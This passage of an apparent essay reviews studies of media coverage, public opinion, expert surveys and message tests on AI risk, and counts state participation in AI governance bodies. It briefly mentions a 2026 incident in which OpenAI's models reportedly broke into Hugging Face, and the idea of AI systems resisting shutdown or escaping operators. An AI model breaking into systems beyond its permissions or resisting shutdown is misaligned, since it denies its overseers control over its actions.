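Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage of AI was largely positive and emphasized its economic side. A more recent study of leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found more nuance and criticism than earlier researchers had assumed. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek et al., 2026) coded 208 articles from a single year of the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall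 Street Journal*. It found a generally cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses than to speculation about the future. The tone was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools.

These findings can fit together, since a reporter can quote three executives and still write a sceptical article. But readers will remember the executives' names. The result on tone also gives editors a practical reason to call someone outside the company, even for a routine product story.

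Some AI companies get far more news coverage than others. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026) gives figures from 12,000 articles published in 2025 across 37 markets. OpenAI had 22% of company-level coverage and Anthropic 4%. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman had 33% of the attention, Elon Musk 27% and Anthropic's Dario Amodei 4%. Anthropic presents itself as the cautious company, but this evidently did not win it much coverage that year. Positive coverage rose around model launches, big conferences and investment announcements, and faded in between. Carma sells media monitoring and benefits when companies worry about their coverage, so its numbers are best read as a rough ranking.

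That may have changed in 2026. Amodei's September essay on slowing down drew wide attention within days, but two weeks of attention is weak evidence of a change. Carma's sample ends in December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face breach, and no study yet shows whether the July incidents changed how much the news covers AI risks or whom it quotes. To find out, researchers would have to use the same method to code coverage from the same outlets before and after July, counting company sources separately from company warnings.

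### Who writes the opinion pages

Opinion articles are a different test because their writers speak at length and in their own words. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched the debate and opinion sections of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023. Of 318 articles that mentioned AI, only 74 were really about it. Three researchers divided up those 74 and classified each by its central argument. "Short-term" meant a concrete, current problem, and "long-term" meant hypothetical scenarios or threats to humanity's existence. "No risk" included articles that mentioned a risk only in passing.

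| Author type | Long-term risk | Short-term risk | No risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Industry | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Industry and academia together | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NGOs | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Politicians | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| All articles | 11 | 31 | 32 |

No politicians, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) or computer scientists wrote articles on long-term risk, although computer scientists were the most common academic authors. They wrote almost entirely about short-term risks. The long-term warnings came mostly from academics in mathematics, economics and philosophy, and all four from mathematics had the same author. Bruinsma and colleagues concluded that an academic elite "owned" the issue in Sweden and that politicians did not yet do so. They saw this as a departure for a country where parties have traditionally led opinion.

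The numbers are small, and the study's totals for most author types differ by one or two articles from the sum of the categories (ten rather than nine for NGOs). About 15% of all the articles dealt with long-term risk. At that rate, a group that wrote ten articles would have roughly a one in five chance of writing none on the subject, so the NGOs' zero could be chance, though it is much less likely that they and the politicians would both score zero by chance. One mathematician accounts for over a third of the long-term total, so the result could have been noticeably different if that person had written less or a different editor had chosen the articles. Because the three researchers split the articles between them, the study provides no measure of how often they would have agreed.

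"Elite" fairly describes who had a voice in these articles, but it is little evidence of who made the decisions. Academics wrote 42% of the articles, while the rules that will bind Swedish companies came from the European Union, as Bruinsma and colleagues themselves point out.

### Which risks make the news

The largest available count of news articles only partly supports critics such as the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, cited by Nielsen, who say that journalists emphasize human extinction and so draw attention away from discrimination, inequality and environmental damage. That count, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could fall into more than one category.

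Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks, including privacy and discrimination, in 32.9%. Existential risks appeared in 7.24%. So extinction did not crowd out other subjects by number of articles, though this count gives a front-page story the same weight as a brief item. Weiss-Blatt is right that the environment gets little attention, since environmental risks appeared in only 1.86%, but the data contain no evidence that extinction stories were the cause.

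The percentages are approximate because OpenAI's GPT-4o did most of the labeling. On a test set, it scored 0.60 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many relevant cases it found with how often its labels were right. Allaham and colleagues therefore reported only the six categories in which it had found at least 70% of the cases. In some of these, more than a third of its labels still differed from the human coders' labels, though many of the differing labels were plausible.

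The model scored 0.90 in their six-country study, which used broader categories. The proportion of articles covering socioeconomic and environmental risks ranged from 25.1% in Israel to 44.6% in South Africa. Malicious use, such as cyberattacks and disinformation, made up more of the coverage in Australia (38.6%) than in the United States (31.1%). South African editors may therefore be more receptive than Israeli ones to campaigners who want to talk about jobs. However, almost two thirds of the articles were American, and the sample included no publications in Hindi, Hebrew or Zulu.

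Political differences within the United States were sharper. Allaham and colleagues sorted 69 American outlets by the ratings of Media Bias Fact Check, a site that assesses news sources. Articles on discrimination and toxic content made up 36.1% of the total at right-wing outlets and 24.9% at left-wing ones. The difference reflects whom the articles presented as victims. Right-wing outlets wrote about chatbots skewed against conservatives and a Google system that portrayed America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminate against applicants of colour and a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error.

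Coverage of malicious use also split along political lines. The right feared that officials would use AI to suppress conservative views, and the left feared that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. In articles about failures of the systems themselves, right-wing outlets focused on catastrophe and loss of control, while left-wing outlets focused on weak safeguards. Campaigners who want coverage on both sides can't assume that a word like "bias" will mean the same thing to both audiences.

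### Going round the press

Being left out of the news makes it harder for a group to attract supporters. One *New York Times* article that Barakat discusses attributed a warning about jobs, disinformation and elections to "civil society groups and academics" without naming any of them. A reader who agreed with the warning would have had nobody to look up, join or donate to. Because reporters reuse familiar sources, a group that misses one story is less likely to appear in the next. None of these researchers tracked groups' membership, so the size of the effect is unknown, but a group seems unlikely to recruit strangers through news that doesn't name it.

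A campaign with money can look for an audience outside the news. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced three initiatives to involve creators and the music industry in AI safety. The most prominent is Team Human, which began on 3 October and calls for international agreements to slow AI down. According to the center's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, more than 60 creators lead it, including the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt, and many have made videos explaining why they joined.

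Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* claims over 300 million combined subscribers. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that many viewers follow several channels, so the number of different people is smaller, and that subscribing to a channel doesn't mean supporting its petition. Even so, a small fraction of that audience would outnumber the people who signed the 2023 pause letter.

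Visitors to the campaign's website can sign a short statement, and Americans give a postal code so that their signature can go to their own representative in Congress. The Center promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn. The website covers scams, deepfakes, artists' livelihoods and children as well as loss of control, so viewers can find a reason to sign even if they aren't worried about extinction.

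Creators replace editors in deciding what gets through, and they have their own incentives. Diario TI reports that nobody paid them to join, but that the Center separately sponsors some videos on AI safety, which the creators must label. This is ordinary practice on YouTube, and the labels help, but the Center, which issued the 2023 extinction statement, is now also paying for part of the alternative to the press. A tenants' group worried about automated evictions could make its own video, but it probably couldn't get a creator as well known as Mark Rober to take part.

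## What surveys and message tests show about concern and action

A video or news story can reach millions of people without changing what any of them does. Surveys can help explain why if we distinguish four things. Awareness is having heard of AI, or of a risk from it. Concern is worrying about it. Salience is how much the issue matters to someone compared with others, such as rent or war. Willingness to act is being ready to sign a petition, write to a politician or join a march. Most polls measure awareness or concern, and both can be high while very few people do anything.

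### Why a worried majority does so little

In October 2026 the Associated Press and the research centre NORC released a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers.

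The 64% of American adults who are worried amount to more than 150 million people. The 2023 pause letter drew tens of thousands of signatures worldwide, so the worried outnumber the signatories by thousands to one. This comparison is rough, because the letter came out three years earlier and many people who are worried now would have disagreed with it or never heard of it.

Two polls from the spring of 2026 suggest part of the reason. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults by phone in mid-March. Seventy percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). But only 30% of employed people were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier, and 48% were not concerned at all (Quinnipiac University,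 2026).

Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* reported a similar pattern in April. Of 1,001 registered voters, 63% said AI hurts privacy and 56% said it hurts job creation, but only 30% said it hurts their own personal lives. The largest share, 43%, said it makes no difference to their lives. People who expect others to lose their jobs have less reason to join a march.

Even a personal stake may not be enough to make people act. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by the Los Angeles Times, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, but he said he could do nothing to control the technology. The political parties gave people like him little help, since few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI as the November midterm elections approached.

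Data centres are an exception. In the Quinnipiac poll, 65% opposed building one in their own community, mostly because of electricity costs, water use and noise, and Birnbaum describes outcries in communities across the country. Residents worried about a planned data centre can go to a local official who can refuse permission, while people worried that AI is moving too fast have no comparable place to go.

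The larger obstacle may be that people care more about other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. In various polls, around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but a politician who ignores the issue may lose few votes if those people care more about something else. The five-country survey came a year before the Hugging Face breach, so AI may have moved up the ranking since then.

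### Awareness and trust in 25 countries

*How People Around the World View AI*, from the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, is the widest recent survey of public awareness and covers 25 countries. Interviewers spoke to 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, mostly by phone in richer countries and face to face in poorer ones. Pew surveyed Americans separately through its regular panel.

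Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *AI awareness around the world*, found that a median of 34% of adults across the countries surveyed had heard or read a lot about AI, while 47% had heard a little and 14% nothing. The share who had heard a lot ranged from 12% in Kenya to 53% in Japan. Awareness rises with national income, which is about $2,200 per person in Kenya and about $86,000 in the United States, where 47% had heard a lot. The share was 14% in India, the only country besides Kenya where fewer than half of adults had heard even a little. However, the share was 52% in France and only 30% in Spain, a gap that income probably does not explain.

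Awareness also differs within countries. In Poland, 68% of people who are online almost constantly had heard a lot about AI, compared with 26% of everyone else. In Hungary, 49% of men had, compared with 27% of women. A campaign that spreads mainly online will therefore tend to reach people who already know about AI, and will miss many women, older people and people with less schooling.

Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. People who had heard more about AI were not necessarily more worried. Those who use the internet constantly were more aware of AI and also more excited about it, while people with less education were less aware and more concerned. Pew asked about AI in general, so awareness of its risks could be much lower than awareness of AI itself. Someone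 who has heard a lot about AI may have heard mostly about useful apps.

Such patterns can change quickly, as the differences by age show. In 18 of the 25 countries, older adults were more concerned than younger ones. In the American poll of October 2026, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that views leaned negative even among younger adults, while more Americans were using chatbots. So using the technology doesn't necessarily make people comfortable with it, and optimists can no longer count on young people to agree with them, at least in the United States.

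Trust affects what worried people ask for. Most people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, including 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians, but only 22% of Greeks did. Americans were split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not. A median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Few of the Indians who expressed trust in their country had heard much about AI, so they may have been judging their government in general. Similarly, Pew Research Center found that people's views of the EU, the United States and China strongly shaped their trust in them as regulators.

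Companies do somewhat worse. In the five-country survey described by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. But distrust of companies does not always lead people to prefer officials. In a December 2025 poll reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% of voters said the technology industry itself should oversee AI, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The top three are too close to rank with confidence in a poll of this size.

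In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult US citizens in February and March 2026, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Yet in a CBS News poll, majorities across age groups and education levels doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. Many people therefore want action from institutions they don't expect to deliver it. That could well discourage them from writing to a representative, but neither poll tested this.

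### Who experts think should act

There is no agreed list of experts on AI risks, so researchers who survey experts have to decide who counts as one, and their choice can affect the results.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used the Delphi method, which collects anonymous judgments in several rounds. In September 2025 its 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk and could explain their ratings. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers and the reasons given, without names, and could revise their own ratings. They repeated this in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, nobody has to defer to a famous colleague, and exchanging reasons can clear up misunderstandings, but the method cannot correct a bias that most of the panel shares.

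The experts held developers and governments most responsible after weighing whether an actor ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm. They judged users, and members of the public affected by AI they don't use themselves, to be most vulnerable, scoring both groups 4 or 5 out of 5 for nearly every risk. The affected public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. One expert argued that giving responsibility to people without the power to reduce a risk would only add to the harm.

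The experts rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable, typically scoring them 2, and gave them comparatively little responsibility. By sector, information, finance and national security looked most exposed. The experts agreed much more at the extremes, reaching consensus on 81% of the combinations of actor and risk rated "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable".

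A low score for responsibility doesn't justify leaving the public out of decisions, because the people who bear the harm have the strongest interest in preventing it. A company that slows down to be careful may fall behind competitors that don't. The researchers describe this as moral hazard, which arises when those who take a risk don't bear its consequences. In their view, regulation, liability or compulsory insurance would have to give companies the incentive to be careful that they now lack.

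The expert panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are. With practical, affordable countermeasures, five risks still exceeded 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks, unemployment and inequality, and environmental harm. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy. A costly cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone, so these percentages are not chances of human extinction.

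The experts were specialists in AI risk, and each rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. These specialists may well be more worried than other AI researchers. Earlier research found that subject experts give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good records do. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America. The study therefore shows whom a large, mostly Western group of risk specialists would hold to account, but we can't infer from it the views of, for example, a Kenyan labour official.

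The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think-tank, asked 350 foreign policy experts to predict how AI and its governance would look in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80% expected governance to be fragmented, and only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep pace. Almost 70% thought frontier AI companies would be the most powerful actors outside governments. One of the group's main worries was that these companies would capture regulators.

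More than 70% of the experts also thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. If they are right, awareness campaigns may matter mostly for their effect on what governments do after an accident, when officials look for existing proposals. The experts thought binding rules would most likely come through an agreement between the United States and China, which would leave most countries out. These are predictions by people who study states, and they may expect weak governance without wanting it.

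### What the 3% figure measures

People who publish AI research, a third group of experts, rarely named existential risk when asked for their main worry about AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, which received 4,260 usable responses between June and July 2024. The survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 respondents answered in their own words. Only 3.4% of the answers named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

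The 3% figure depends heavily on the question's wording. Respondents could name only one worry and had no list to choose from, and even the most common answer came from barely one in ten. A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity but worries more about election fakes this year would not be counted in the 3%.

The results also depend on how the answers were sorted. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team did it by hand and that it involved subjective judgment. "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" counted as existential risk. A worry about using AI for high-stakes decisions without knowing that it shares our interests went under "alignment and control", a separate category with 4.0%. "Disempowerment", the loss of human agency, had another 1.0%. Together these three categories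 make up at most 8.4%, since one answer could have up to three labels. Adding the vaguer categories of "safety" and "advanced AI" raises the maximum to 12%, which is still a minority but three and a half times the headline figure.

Karanam acknowledges that the 3% is not the full story, but the answer in her article's title, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far. The survey shows that existential risk is rarely a researcher's main worry, but it doesn't show how many researchers worry about it at all.

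Other surveys of AI researchers and risk specialists used different questions and produced very different numbers. Severin Field, then a fellow of a Cambridge research programme on AI safety, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. His paper, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), also cites the organisation AI Impacts, which asked researchers to estimate the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

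| Survey | What respondents had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Name one thing that worries them most | 3.4% named existential risk |
| AI Impacts, as cited by Field | Give the probability of catastrophic outcomes | Roughly 40% gave more than 10% |
| Field | Say whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Field | Say whether catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% agreed |
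| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Choose three top concerns from 24 | 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice |

These results are compatible, because the same person can think catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance, agree that colleagues should be concerned about it, find newspaper coverage of it overstated, and still name misinformation as their main worry. It is therefore misleading for a campaigner to quote only the 40% or for a critic to quote only the 3%.

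O'Donovan and colleagues object to the probability question. They argue that it implies researchers can foresee the future, hides their uncertainty, and comes from an organisation focused on existential risk. The objection is reasonable, since few people have any method for working out such a number. But an open question is also biased, because it favours whatever comes to mind first, and in the summer of 2024 people were more likely to think of fake videos than of an AI model escaping human control.

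The survey is also weak evidence about the frontier companies. More than three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, the questionnaire was only in English, and the response rate was 7.6%. The survey took place two years before the breach at Hugging Face. Researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most things a person can) was inevitable were more likely to raise existential risk or alignment than those who did not (5% compared with 1%).

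Answers to other questions suggest that researchers and the public may have more in common than the press debate implies. When asked to pick AI's harms from a list, researchers chose the same top three as a sample of the British public had in 2023: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But about 36% of the British sample thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of researchers.

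### Do sceptics just not know the arguments?

Field suspected that some experts dismiss catastrophic risks because they have never met the arguments for them. He asked his 111 respondents how well they knew certain concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Some 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. For scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, the figure was 58%. (The paper's summary says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

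Experts who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to be less likely to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

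The link has at least two other explanations. People who already worry about AI are more likely to read about safety, so concern may lead to knowledge. Also, about 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary and worry a lot. Even a few such people could produce much of the correlation in a group of 111.

Field's experiment gives some reason to doubt that unfamiliarity is the main cause. Each participant read one short passage, chosen at random from three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Opinions changed so little that the differences could be due to chance. A course or a long conversation might do more, since a few paragraphs can't teach someone a field, but an organisation that sends sceptical engineers an essay probably won't persuade many of them.

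### Which messages people say would move them

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which message would get ordinary people to act, in a study of 1,063 people from online survey panels in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They work for the communications agency Blue State, the think-tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI.

The study's stated aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting their local representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The messages were similar in length so that longer ones would not have an advantage. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least persuasive of four messages picked at random.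 On average, a participant saw each message three or four times, alongside different messages.

This technique is called maximum difference scaling. A message scores well if people often choose it as best and seldom as worst. Because people have to choose, the results show what they would put first. On the usual rating scale, they can call everything important, as many Americans did when they gave human control and workers' jobs almost equal support.

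The researchers weighted the results to match the population by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote, and averaged them by theme. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed closely by messages about children, which scored consistently well however the researchers worded them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly. Participants were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest.

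The ranking varied by group. People over 65 responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, and those aged 25 to 34 to messages about inequality. Trump voters were among the few groups to favour messages about weapons. According to the paper's summary, existential risk was the worst theme across all demographics, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

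Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations. People defend themselves against reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. The researchers admit they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI.

The explanation about experience fits best. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better, perhaps because people have seen photographs of Hiroshima and can picture a bomb. The researchers attribute some of that score to current worries about global security. A parent needs no technical knowledge to imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply in August 2025 after news of a teenager's death, while searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low through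 the open letters and the Bletchley Park summit. Search figures are a crude measure of concern, since people may search out of curiosity.

Three messages are too few to represent a theme reliably. Mental health would have scored around average without one very low-scoring message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. An unusually good or bad message about extinction could have shifted that theme's score too. Because the scores are relative, last place does not mean that a theme's messages had no effect or put people off. Everyone in the study saw a message, so we can't tell whether even the highest-scoring ones made anyone readier to act.

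The test also didn't check whether participants later signed anything or wrote to anyone. They only picked messages on a screen, and saying that a message would move you takes much less effort than finding out who your representative is and contacting them. In the researchers' own focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs, the winning theme, but seldom connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs might therefore win a test and still lead more people to retrain than to petition.

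### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a version of Sarah Shoker's complaint that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

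Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then reported how concerned they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. People were already much more worried about immediate harms than existential ones.

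This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi assigned headlines at random, so they can attribute the change in concern to what people read, which the opinion polls don't allow. The experiments measured only readers' concern, though, so they don't show whether editors or ministers neglect present harms. Reading a few headlines in a survey is also much less exposure than years of news coverage.

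The two studies are compatible because Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, while Trippenbach and colleagues measured which message people found most motivating. Talk of extinction can make people more worried about extinction and still be a poor way to recruit them. That makes it less useful to campaigners than its supporters hope, but also less harmful than critics fear, because it can leave people's other worries intact.

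Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigns should start with jobs, children and relationships, then connect them to general rules such as testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. Those rules would also help with the largest dangers. For instance, anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory safety tests that later detect more serious dangers. The researchers recognise that this might fail, because politicians could respond with only age limits or parental controls. People who mainly fear loss of control have good reason to worry about that outcome, since an age limit on a chatbot would not restrain a system that escapes its operators.

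In the October 2026 poll, keeping AI under human control was about as popular an aim as protecting workers, and it is close to what many campaigners on existential risk want. They may do better by asking for human control than by warning of extinction. Opinion may also have changed since the message test, which took place nine months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and gave people a real example of AI acting outside its limits. Nobody appears to have repeated the test since, though it would be cheap to do.

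In the five-country survey, women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average about AI's negative effects. But Trippenbach and colleagues recommend targeting "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who are highly educated and mostly in mid-level office jobs, and "World Guardians", who are relatively affluent, because both groups already vote, protest or sign petitions. Recruiting them first makes sense for a campaign with a small budget, but it could fail to broaden participation beyond the kinds of people who already take part. The researchers also warn that the five countries, all fairly rich democracies, do not represent the Global South, where awareness and trust in government can be very different.

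A campaign would have to measure what people do to learn which messages lead them to act. A website such as Team Human's could show visitors different messages at random, record how many sign, and ask a month later whether they had contacted a representative or joined a group. Membership and donation records would show whether their interest lasted.

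## Which governments cooperate, by the record of memberships

Governments' engagement is easier to trace than the public's because states sign declarations and join organisations under their own names. The best-known count of these memberships is in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. The group chose seven initiatives outside the UN and checked which of the 193 member states took part in each. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none.

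### What the count of 118 measures

The seven initiatives were:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries (2019);
- the AI principles of the G20 group of large economies (2019);
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022 to 2024);
- the ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022);
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023);
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023);
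- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024).

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven. They make up 3.6% of UN members, while the 118 countries that took part in none make up 61%. The other 68 took part in some, 44 of them in only one or two. Africa had the largest share of countries in none (48 of 54), followed by Asia and the Pacific (44 of 54) and Latin America and the Caribbean (25 of 33). Only one of the 23 Eastern European countries was in none, and every country in the group of Western European and similar states took part in at least one.

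The top group has seven countries partly because of which initiatives were counted. Only G7 members could issue the G7 statement, so no other country could have taken part in all seven initiatives. Two more countries took part in the other six, so the top group would have had nine members without the G7 statement.

The figure of 118 also depends on what the advisory body left out: regional agreements, two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, and a 2021 recommendation on AI ethics that all members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, had adopted. A country that had adopted the UNESCO text and helped write the African Union's AI strategy could therefore be counted as not participating. The count also treats signing a declaration as equal to spending two years in a drafting group.

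Many of the 118 countries were not eligible to join. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the G7, G20 and OECD choose their members by economic status, although the OECD lets non-members adopt its AI principles. By 2024 nine had done so, including Brazil and Argentina. So the count is good evidence that rich countries set up the early forums mostly among themselves, but weaker evidence that other countries weren't interested.

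The count is also out of date. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) repeated it a year later in the present tense, although several things had changed. The Global Partnership had moved closer to the OECD after struggling with an unclear mandate and an uncertain budget. The G7 had opened a Friends Group for its Hiroshima Process, a set of voluntary principles for developers of advanced AI, and 54 states had joined, including Kenya, Nigeria, Laos and Vietnam. More than 60 countries endorsed the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025. The New Delhi Declaration and the UN Global Dialogue then allowed more governments to take part. A new count on the same basis would almost certainly show fewer than 118 countries taking part in none of the initiatives.

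Countries that joined the most initiatives have also changed their positions. The United States, which took part in all seven, refused to endorse the Paris statement, as did Britain. A longer list of supporting countries doesn't show that an initiative is thriving, either. When the G7 leaders met in June 2026, their texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, according to Tanner and colleagues.

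### Agreements about risk and agreements about supply

Many of the newer memberships have little to do with AI risks, so a longer list of international bodies can give a false impression of cooperation on safety.

The network of AI safety institutes deals most directly with risk, because its members work on shared ways of testing advanced models. The United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine other founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. China was not among them. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, describes how Canada linked its new institute and the Canadian developer Cohere to testing protocols that others already shared. This work needs technical staff, so the network would probably stay small even if it were open to all governments.

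The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, produced the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of the European Union, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). As its title suggests, it deals with risks to people's rights more than with dangerous capabilities. The Council of Europe's 46 members drafted it with the European Union, observers such as the United States, Japan and Mexico, and six other states: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Peru and Uruguay.

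Any state may apply to join the convention, but Natorski lists no African government among the drafters. Experts, companies and civil society groups contributed early on. The states then held the most sensitive negotiations in private at the request of the United States, which did not want observers to see each government's position.

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in July 2025, has a much broader purpose. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports 10 African and 12 Asian signatories, plus others including Russia, Serbia and Brazil. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran,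 Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

The World AI Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members by 9 November, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026), published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. China was the first to ratify the agreement, on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, on the Russian business site Klerk.ru. Signing is only a first step towards being bound by the agreement, so the 38 signatures mainly record intentions.

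Safety is one of WAICO's stated aims. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes the goal as steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". But the practical work is mostly about access. The RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists wider access to AI technology and services among the objectives in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Klerk.ru also mentions joint research, education, and AI for industry and medicine.

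At the conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If the other 37 members split all of them evenly, each would get about 27 a year. That could help a small ministry a lot, but it would help Indonesia or Brazil much less.

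Thirteen African countries, including Sudan, Tanzania and Togo, had signed up to WAICO by the end of July, although participants in the July dialogue at Brookings said it had few African members. Only six African countries had taken part in any of the seven earlier initiatives, so at least seven of the 13 had been in none of them. WAICO has therefore brought in governments that the Western-led forums had not reached. It remains unclear what these governments have committed to, and the Brookings participants thought WAICO had more to do with appearances than with clear commitments.

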